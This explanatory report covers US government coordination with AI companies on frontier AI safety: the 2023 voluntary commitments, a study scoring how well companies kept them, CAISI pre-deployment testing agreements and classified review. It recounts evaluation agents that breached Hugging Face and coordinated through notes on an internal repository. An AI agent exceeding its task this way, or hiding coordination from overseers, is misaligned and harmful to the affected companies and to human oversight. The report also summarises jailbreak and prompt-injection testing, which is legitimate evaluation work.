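# How the US government and AI companies have coordinated on frontier AI safety since 2023: voluntary commitments, testing agreements and secret channels

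## Who coordinates with whom, and what do the terms mean?

Since 2023, the US government has dealt with the safety of the most capable AI models mainly by agreement with the companies that build them. The companies have made public promises to the White House and let a small testing center in the Commerce Department examine their models. Since June 2026, they have also submitted models to a review whose benchmarks are classified and whose rules the White House has not published. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring companies to have models tested before release.

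Officials worry mainly about models that could help someone break into computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. Another worry became concrete in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during testing, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

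### What a frontier model is, and what its maker knows

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A model that qualified in 2023 no longer does, because newer models are more capable. "Covered frontier model" is a narrower, official term from the executive order of June 2, 2026 (the June order). It applies to a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets through a classified process. A frontier model is therefore not necessarily "covered", and outsiders can't tell for certain whether it is.

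The company that trains such a model knows more about it than the government does. It has the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), the training data and the logs of its own tests. It can use the model internally for months before outsiders learn it exists. It can also run the model without safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. A member of the public who asks for help with a cyberattack may get a refusal, which is weak evidence about what the model could do.

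Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model by someone outside the company before the model is released. Developers frequently give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published May 5, 2026. By then the testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

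One of the summer's incidents began with activity that only OpenAI could see at the time. In August 2026 two OpenAI researchers traced a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, back to early May. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with their security tasks and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Nolan recounts that the notes eventually became a sort of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and handed off work.

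The government has its own secrets that bear on safety, including the details of how nuclear weapons work and what it has learned about foreign hackers by spying. A company cannot properly check whether its model gives correct and dangerous answers about weapons design without help from people who have that knowledge.

### The government bodies and the companies

Two White House offices recur. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under the president's science adviser, does the same for science and technology. The text of the June order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has both consulted on the new review while three other bodies lead it:

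- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks. Its director decides which models count as covered.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure.
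- The Treasury also has the job of forming a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order contains no explanation for giving this to a finance ministry, though banks are an obvious target.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its official initials have been CAISSI since autumn 2026, because the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's main point of contact for testing, establish voluntary agreements with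 developers and lead the unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor the rest of government are legally required to heed its findings.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, has the expertise to judge whether a model reveals weapons secrets. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a new group, the Super Intelligence Force. Four senior officials lead it, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

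A handful of companies coordinate with the government. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. Microsoft builds its own models and sells access to other companies' models. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses to train models. Not all of them take part in every arrangement. CAISI named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as testing partners in its announcements of August 2024 and May 2026. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord, a joint pledge of September 29, 2026, but Microsoft did not.

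### Five kinds of instrument

The word "agreement" gets used loosely in this field, for documents with very different legal weight.

| Instrument | Who signs | Is the text public? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Company leaders, sometimes with the president | Yes | Bad publicity; no set penalty |
| Testing agreement | A company and CAISI | No | Terms not public; CAISI cannot fine a company or block a release |
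| Executive order | The president | Normally | Discipline inside government; no penalty for companies unless a statute supplies one |
| Procurement contract | An agency and a company | Seldom in full | Termination, damages, possible exclusion from later contracts |
| Statute | The president, after Congress passes it | Yes | Whatever penalties the statute contains |

A public pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a promise to the government that no law requires a company to make or keep. The companies' 2023 promises were voluntary commitments, and so is the Accord. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A pledge may still have limited legal effect,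 since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise could in principle count as deception.

Testing agreements are more specific and less visible. They give CAISI access to models before and after release, for evaluation and research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who described the current agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as "updated MOUs". An MOU (memorandum of understanding) usually records what two parties intend to do and is not a contract that either could enforce in court. It is impossible to tell without the text whether these MOUs contain any binding clauses, for example on confidentiality.

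An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The June order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework. It expressly provides that the section on the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, and nobody can sue to enforce the order. An order can impose requirements on companies when an existing statute gives the president that power. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 used such a power to impose testing and reporting requirements on developers. Orders may not last long; Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

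Procurement contracts address safety only as a condition of the purchase, but they bind both sides, and a large customer has influence that a testing center lacks. In May 2026, the Department of War announced the biggest recent example, a set of agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists these agreements among the administration's achievements.

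Statutes are the firmest instrument, but no federal statute specifically covers frontier AI safety. The FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation, was before Congress in October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By then several states had passed laws on safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois had added audits. Older federal statutes that were not written with AI in mind also apply to AI companies. In the summer of 2026, the government's use of export-control powers shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). A company deciding whether to "volunteer" therefore has some idea of what officials can do by other means.

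### Three degrees of secrecy

Information is classified when an authorized official determines that disclosing it could damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it, and leaking it can be a crime. The main example in this report is the benchmarks under the June order. In general the government can classify only what it owns, produces or controls, so a company's model does not become classified just because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes such information secret from the moment it exists, whoever came up with it.

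A larger body of material below this is confidential in the everyday sense, as distinct from "Confidential", the lowest level of classification. Some of it is secret because a company has a right to keep it secret. Model weights are a typical trade secret, valuable because competitors do not have them. When a company lends a model to the government, a nondisclosure agreement can also protect what officials learn from it. The June order provides for nondisclosure requirements and intellectual property protections whenever a developer gives access to a covered model.

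Officials have chosen not to publish the rest, including the framework that sets out how companies may submit models under the June order. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be classified. A White House official told reporters that the framework was finished by the deadline of August 1, 2026, and the administration planned to brief companies three days later, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It was still not public in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

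The kind of secrecy matters because different people can lift each one. Classified material can be released only after a formal decision to declassify it, and a trade secret only with the company's consent. A document that is merely unpublished needs neither and could be released at any time.

### What freedom-of-information law does with company secrets

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The act does not cover a company's own files or White House units whose only function is to advise the president. Exemption 1 protects classified records. Exemption 4 protects two kinds of company secrets, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the act. The first is trade secrets, which the federal appeals court in Washington defines narrowly, roughly as valuable secret plans, formulas,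 processes or devices used in making a product. The second is commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential.

The second branch became much wider in 2019. Agencies had generally needed to show that disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. Then a South Dakota newspaper asked for the food-stamp revenue of individual stores, and the case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, reached the Supreme Court. The justices dropped the harm requirement, overturning more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has given some assurance that it will do likewise. (A 2016 amendment separately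 requires agencies to foresee harm from a release, and courts have disagreed about how much of the old test that brings back.)

AI companies can easily meet this standard. A developer that hands over its test logs under a nondisclosure agreement has kept them private and has a written assurance of confidentiality. Officials then have little discretion to release the logs, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such material without legal authority.

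Exemption 4 fits the government's own writing much less well. "Person" includes a company but not a federal agency, so a rulebook that officials drafted is not information "obtained from a person", even if some passages reveal a company's secrets. To withhold the whole framework, an agency would probably need another exemption. The exemption for internal deliberations does not normally protect a policy once the government has adopted it.

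### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 4, 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments |
| September 12, 2023 | Eight more companies join |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs an order with testing and reporting requirements |
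| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute |
| August 2024 | The institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| April 2026 | The White House removes CAISI's new director after four days |
| May 2026 | The Department of War announces agreements with eight AI companies |
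| May 5, 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| May 21, 2026 | Trump calls off the signing of a draft order on AI and security |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the June order |
| June 2026 | The administration stops CAISI from publishing model assessments, Transformer reports |
| Summer 2026 | An export-control order shuts down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days |
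| Summer 2026 | OpenAI limits access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before wider release |
| July 2026 | CAISI's next director resigns |
| August 1, 2026 | Deadline for the framework, which the White House says it met |
| August 4, 2026 | Officials brief AI companies on the framework |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the Accord |
| October 4, 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
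| December 3, 2026 | Officials and the six signatories meet to set dates for carrying out the Accord, according to Reuters |

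## What did the companies promise the White House in 2023, and did they do it?

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, set out in a three-page list. Eight more companies joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The sixteen companies did not include xAI. They ranged from OpenAI and Google, which trained some of the most capable models in the world, to Palantir, a data-analysis company not known to develop frontier models.

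Officials meant the promises to be temporary. The covering page of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes them as only a first step toward binding obligations, and in September the White House called them a "bridge to government action". In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the center's Paul Scharre also called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a briefing by the law firm DWT, said they would provide "some measure of accountability" until binding rules were in place.

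### Which models the promises cover, and for how long

Promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The July text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies therefore did not promise to test or report on the models they had already released.

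The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every flagship model released since then. If it means the time of each release, they don't cover a new model that is only the second best in the world. The word "overall" is also a problem, because a modest model trained specifically for biology could be dangerous without being more powerful overall than GPT-4.

For the second group of companies, the White House changed which models the promises covered. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the best one the same company has already produced. Without this change, the promises would have meant little for a company like Salesforce, whose models were well behind GPT-4.

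The companies "intend" the promises to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text contains no end date, no procedure for withdrawing, and no provision for who decides when that condition has been met.

### Testing, information sharing and model weights

The testing promise concerns red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find out what harm it can do. Companies commit to red-team their models internally and with outside experts, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They are to give significant attention to five areas:

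- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- what the model can do with tools, including control of physical equipment
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

The text sets no minimum amount of testing and no pass mark, and it does not require a company to delay a release if the model does badly. The promise covers only public releases, so it does not apply to models that a company uses only internally. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach of 2026 were evaluating an unreleased model.

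The White House's fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is firmer than the text of the commitments. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing AI systems "before their release". The testing commitment itself contains no such deadline, although the one on public reporting refers to tests of a model's fitness for deployment. The September text is looser still, and asks companies to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is a bit circular, because companies use red-teaming to find out what a model can do.

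On information sharing, the commitment is again weaker in the text than in the fact sheet. According to the fact sheet, the companies committed to share information on risks with industry and governments, but in the text they commit to "work toward" doing so. Their only definite duty is to establish or join a forum for developing safety standards and best practices. That forum "can" help members exchange information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies will also engage closely with governments "as appropriate". The text doesn't name an agency to receive the information or any event, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, that a company must report. A company could join a forum, tell the government nothing of substance for years and still argue that it had kept the commitment.

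The promise on model weights is more concrete. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers and strip out its safeguards. Companies commit to limit access to people whose job requires it, to set up a robust program for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The insider program must be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable intellectual property, so a company with poor security is held to a low standard. The promise also covers only unreleased weights, so Meta could keep giving away the weights of its Llama models.

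### The other five promises

| Promise | What the company commits to do | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty program | No minimum reward and no deadline for fixing a flaw |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Develop watermarks or records of origin, and a tool to check whether its system made a given item | Omits text, and exempts content that is easy to recognize as artificial |
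| Public reporting | Publish a report for every significant new public release in scope, with capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and results of adversarial testing | Dangerous-capability results only so far as they are "responsible to publicly disclose" |
| Research on societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children | Companies commit "generally", with no amounts or measures |
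| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, help citizens understand AI | No amounts; a company chooses its own projects |

The reporting promise is by far the easiest to check, because a company keeps it by publishing something. To check most of the others, outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to reveal.

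### How researchers scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive check of all sixteen signatories. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, presented it at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society.

The researchers used the wording of the commitments to divide the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per promise. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if its own publications up to December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They read each company's main documents, then ran an automated search with Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the pages it found.

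Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Companies earned about half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the result is less impressive than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it substantial agreement. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

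Indicators tied to a model were scored on each company's flagship at the end of 2024. OpenAI's was o1, Anthropic's was the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Microsoft's was its own Phi-4, although Microsoft also sold access to OpenAI's much stronger models. All of these models are long out of date, so the scores reflect the companies seventeen months after the first promises.

### One score worked through: Anthropic and its weights

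The promise on weights has three indicators. The first is secure storage, and a company earns the point only if it has controls that specifically protect the weights, not just good general cloud security. Anthropic scored 1 because it had written that it was introducing two-party control, under which no one can act alone, and other measures to protect weights.

The insider threat criterion requires a company to have a detection program that covers its models or AI services. Anthropic received another score of 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public plan for managing catastrophic risks, mentioned an insider risk program as part of a security standard.

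To earn the point for access control, a company has to restrict the weights to staff who need them for their role. The same policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically state that the company restricted access to weights, so Anthropic got a 0 here and scored two out of three, or 67%, for the promise. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, with points for secure storage and access control but none for insider threats.

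The scores depended heavily on phrasing. Cohere wrote that only authorized employees who needed access for their role could use its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. It got a 0 for access because infrastructure is not the same as model weights. Google got a 1 for limiting access to necessary personnel, although the published justification for that score does not mention weights either. With three indicators, one such judgment moves a company's score by 33 percentage points.

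### The results

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

The six companies at the top, all above 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that four of them founded in July 2023. The other ten averaged 41%. Membership itself earned two points, or about 7 percentage points, because the scorers accepted the forum as a place where companies share information about risks. That explains only a small part of the gap of 34 percentage points between the two groups. More likely, companies with frontier models and large safety teams had more to publish. Several of the promises also suited their business better.

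The companies' average score for each promise ranged from 17% for protecting model weights to 92% for marking AI-generated content. The 92% overstates the industry's performance because companies whose flagship models made no audio or images got full marks automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies with flagship models that made audio or images averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

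Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The study is inconsistent about Palantir, because its detailed results give the company all three points by default for not developing frontier models. That score raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Under either scoring, no company that demonstrably had weights to protect got all three points.

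On information sharing, all sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium that the AI Safety Institute had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements. The researchers required a sustained channel for non-public information, so testimony to Congress and sales to federal agencies did not count. This standard is stricter than the promise, which was only to "work toward" sharing.

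### What a zero can and cannot prove

A zero means the researchers did not find adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it.

IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sold or provided services to customers for detecting insider threats, but they scored zero on insider threats because they had not clearly stated that they used such measures for their own AI models. At least one of them probably did. Salesforce also scored zero for internal red-teaming. It had reported 19 internal exercises but had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

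Security is a special case because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that, since at least one company had met each of the three indicators, others could probably disclose more without harm.

 

That reply holds for the existence of a safeguard, since an attacker learns little from knowing that a company has an insider threat program. But a public document can hardly prove that the program works.

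The companies had not promised to publish anything about model weights, so publishing nothing did not break a promise. They had committed to disclose their red-teaming procedures and, for new models in scope, the results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Google and Meta each described adversarial testing of their flagship models but did not report the results, and they scored zero. Those zeros come closer to broken promises than any of the scores on weights, though a company could answer that its model was behind the industry frontier when it came out and therefore out of scope.

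The scores can also overstate what companies did. The researchers took companies' statements about themselves at face value and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A score of 1 doesn't mean the promise changed what a company did. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but companies also do this to advertise their models.

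Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review got similar results when she contacted the first seven signatories a year after they signed. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting.

### The design flaw and the proposed remedy

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how the White House set up the commitments. The companies made their promises in public, but nobody created a way to monitor what they did or to inform the public about it.

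They recommend more precise promises, each with a statement of the evidence that would show a company had kept it. They also recommend tailoring promises to a company's role, since a company without models has no weights to guard. Finally, they want public verification, for example through a report six months after signing that describes what the company did for each promise and whether it would have done so anyway.

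A company's own report would not be enough. Eight of the sixteen had already published some account of their conduct, and the researchers disagreed with parts of those accounts. Meta, for instance, counted publishing information about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. For weight security, a more promising check would be an independent inspector who sees the confidential details and publishes only a verdict. The 2023 text does not provide for such an inspection.

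### What became of the promises after January 2025

The commitments were never part of Biden's executive order, so Trump's revocation of it did not cancel them. No one formally ended them, but public reporting on them is now harder to find.

Anthropic had gone furthest. Its online hub listed 72 promises at launch, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, and Wang and colleagues held it up as an example for the industry. In early 2025 the company removed several of the 2023 White House commitments from the hub, apparently without notice. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted the change. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honor the commitments, according to People of Color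 in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Anthropic still maintains the page and last updated it on July 23, 2026. The sections on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting describe much of what the company promised in 2023, including outside testing, bug bounties and reports on new models. They link this work to other pledges, including those sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but do not mention the White House list. The other published accounts that Wang and colleagues cite mostly date from 2023 and 2024. No signatory had promised regular progress reports, so companies that stopped publishing them did not break a promise by stopping.

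State law now covers some of the same issues as the 2023 promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, and it covers how the company protects model weights. The 2023 text does not specify whether a state law counts as the regulation that would end the promises.

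## How does the government test a model before release?

In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to have outside experts attack their models, but they did not promise to let the government do it. Under the testing agreements, a company gives CAISI a model, often before the public can use it, and CAISI's staff try to find out how much the model would help a hacker or someone making a weapon. They share their findings with the company, which decides whether to release the model.

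### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 29, 2024. Under each memorandum, the institute receives "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements also provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the agreements went further than the 2023 commitments because officials could review the models themselves.

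OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the news on X, writing that it was important for this to happen at the national level. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interpreted this as a criticism of SB 1047, a California safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision. Unlike a voluntary memorandum, the bill would have imposed penalties on companies that violated it.

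The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had revised the older partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy program of July 2025, but it did not publish the changes. In 2024 NIST presented the agreements as a way to advance AI safety, and in 2026 it added that they would give the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition". The practical work changed less. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that CAISI's core function is still to evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The article describes the five companies with agreements as every major frontier lab in the country,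 which leaves out Meta.

### What the public knows of the terms

The fullest official account of the unpublished terms is one slide in a presentation to a NIST advisory committee on March 27, 2026. According to that presentation, NIST (2026), the memoranda provide for:

- privileged access to models before and after deployment
- confidential sharing of test results, to improve safeguards and testing methods
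- a waiver of the company's terms of service, so that testers may jailbreak the model and probe it for security flaws

Jailbreaking a model means getting it to answer a request that its safeguards should block. An ordinary customer who keeps trying may lose their account, so testers need the waiver.

The slide lists "3 MOUs with Frontier labs", although NIST had announced only two by then. A third company may already have signed, or the slide may be loosely worded. The same entry also includes the British institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government.

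Companies have added little detail. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that the company's agreement covers joint work to test its frontier models, assess safeguards and help mitigate national security and large-scale public safety risks. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes her statement and reports that Microsoft made a similar agreement with the British institute.

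NIST has not disclosed how early a company must hand over a model, how long the testers may keep it, or which models count as "major". The 30-day window in the June order belongs to a separate process. It is also unclear whether CAISI needs a company's consent to publish a result, and how either side can withdraw. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the administration had not disclosed what controls, if any, it expected to impose on a model that did badly.

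### Getting access to the model

The best public descriptions of an evaluation are two technical reports from 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1. CAISI and the British institute wrote them together, under the names US AISI and UK AISI. CAISI's methods have surely changed since then, but it has not published anything as detailed about a more recent American model under these agreements.

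In both cases the testers had access to the model for what they called a limited period before release, but they did not say how many days. Their software sent text to the model and received text back, so the company did not have to hand over the weights.

By 2025, the testers had much deeper access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the American and British testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

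Testers want an unprotected version because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. If they ask how to make a pathogen more contagious, an unprotected model answers, and a biologist can then judge whether the answer would work. Anthropic added that testers can also use an undefended model to develop an attack, which they then refine against increasingly strong defenses.

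To estimate the danger from a release, testers need to know both what the model can do and how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Testing only a version without safeguards is not enough, because the public doesn't get that version.

Critics had worried that government testers' access to models was too shallow. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the British institute had received only the shallowest access when it tested the original Sonnet model before its June 2024 release, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. Testers with so little access could easily miss a dangerous ability that users later found, because users have far more time and will have better techniques. The inference about Sonnet may have been wrong, because it rested on Anthropic's silence, but the general argument is sound. The access that Anthropic described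 a year later addresses much of the concern.

### Running the tests

CAISI's national security evaluations cover cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. CAISI also runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. In other tests, it checks whether attackers can hijack agents (models that take actions with software tools) by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. For these tests, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also uses a system that generates attacks, keeps the most effective ones and varies them, to measure how much effort it takes to exploit a model.

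CAISI gets some of its test questions from private benchmarks, through research agreements with organizations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. Private benchmarks are valuable because the questions and answers of a public one may have been in a model's training data.

The technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) sets out the order of work:

1. Staff run a preliminary version of the tests on a small development set of tasks.
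2. They read the results for problems that make the model look less capable than it is, and adjust the prompts and the test environment.
3. They run the full set.
4. They review the results and write up their findings.

Many of the tasks require the model to act as an agent. The testers' software gives the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done. The model proposes a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and includes the output in the next prompt. This continues until the model solves the task or runs out of steps. For cyber tasks, the tools include Ghidra, a program for taking apart compiled software to see how it works.

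The second step matters because a model that finds a security flaw but writes its command in the wrong format scores zero, just like a model that finds nothing. The early version of o1 that OpenAI provided had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so they made more changes and ran everything again.

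Even a careful test is more likely to understate than to overstate what a model can do. The testers spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, and users might spend more. The testers also warned that after release, users would probably find better techniques and more thorough ways around the safeguards.

### When the work becomes classified

The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) went further, reporting that the three companies' models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording also allows evaluations that are partly or wholly unclassified.

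NIST has not published a rule for when an evaluation moves to a classified setting. It probably moves when the questions or the correct answers are secret. Biologists can grade many answers using published papers, but graders need secret data to check an answer about nuclear weapon design. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it could also see what the government asks, and a list of questions about weapons can reveal secrets.

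It isn't clear how a company's model gets into a classified setting. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the simple exchange of text used in 2024 would not work from inside one. The company could install the model on government computers, which means moving some of its most valuable property, or officials could approve the company's own secure facility. Either way, only company employees with clearances could see the classified results.

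### What the company gets back, and who decides

In both 2024 tests, the two institutes gave the company their initial findings before it released the model. The company could use them to fix a flaw, add a safeguard or delay the release, or it could do nothing. Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether the model is "safe or appropriate for release".

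That disclaimer fits the arrangement, because CAISI has no published pass mark and cannot block a release. The company gets free expert testing, and the government learns about new models before their release. NIST calls the resulting changes to products "voluntary product improvements".

Companies also use a model internally before they release it to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a period of restricted internal use. OpenAI's own alignment tests were a condition for letting staff use the model more widely as a coding agent. The published terms of CAISI's agreements refer to access before deployment, but they do not establish that CAISI gets access before the company's own employees and agents start working with the model.

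### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI doesn't have enough specialists to judge every kind of threat, so it borrows others through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce dates from November 20, 2024, though some accounts, including *US to evaluate upcoming models*, mistakenly date it to 2026.

The founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from:

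- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. Its remit includes radiological and nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, making it wider than the three domains in CAISI's summary of its national security evaluations.

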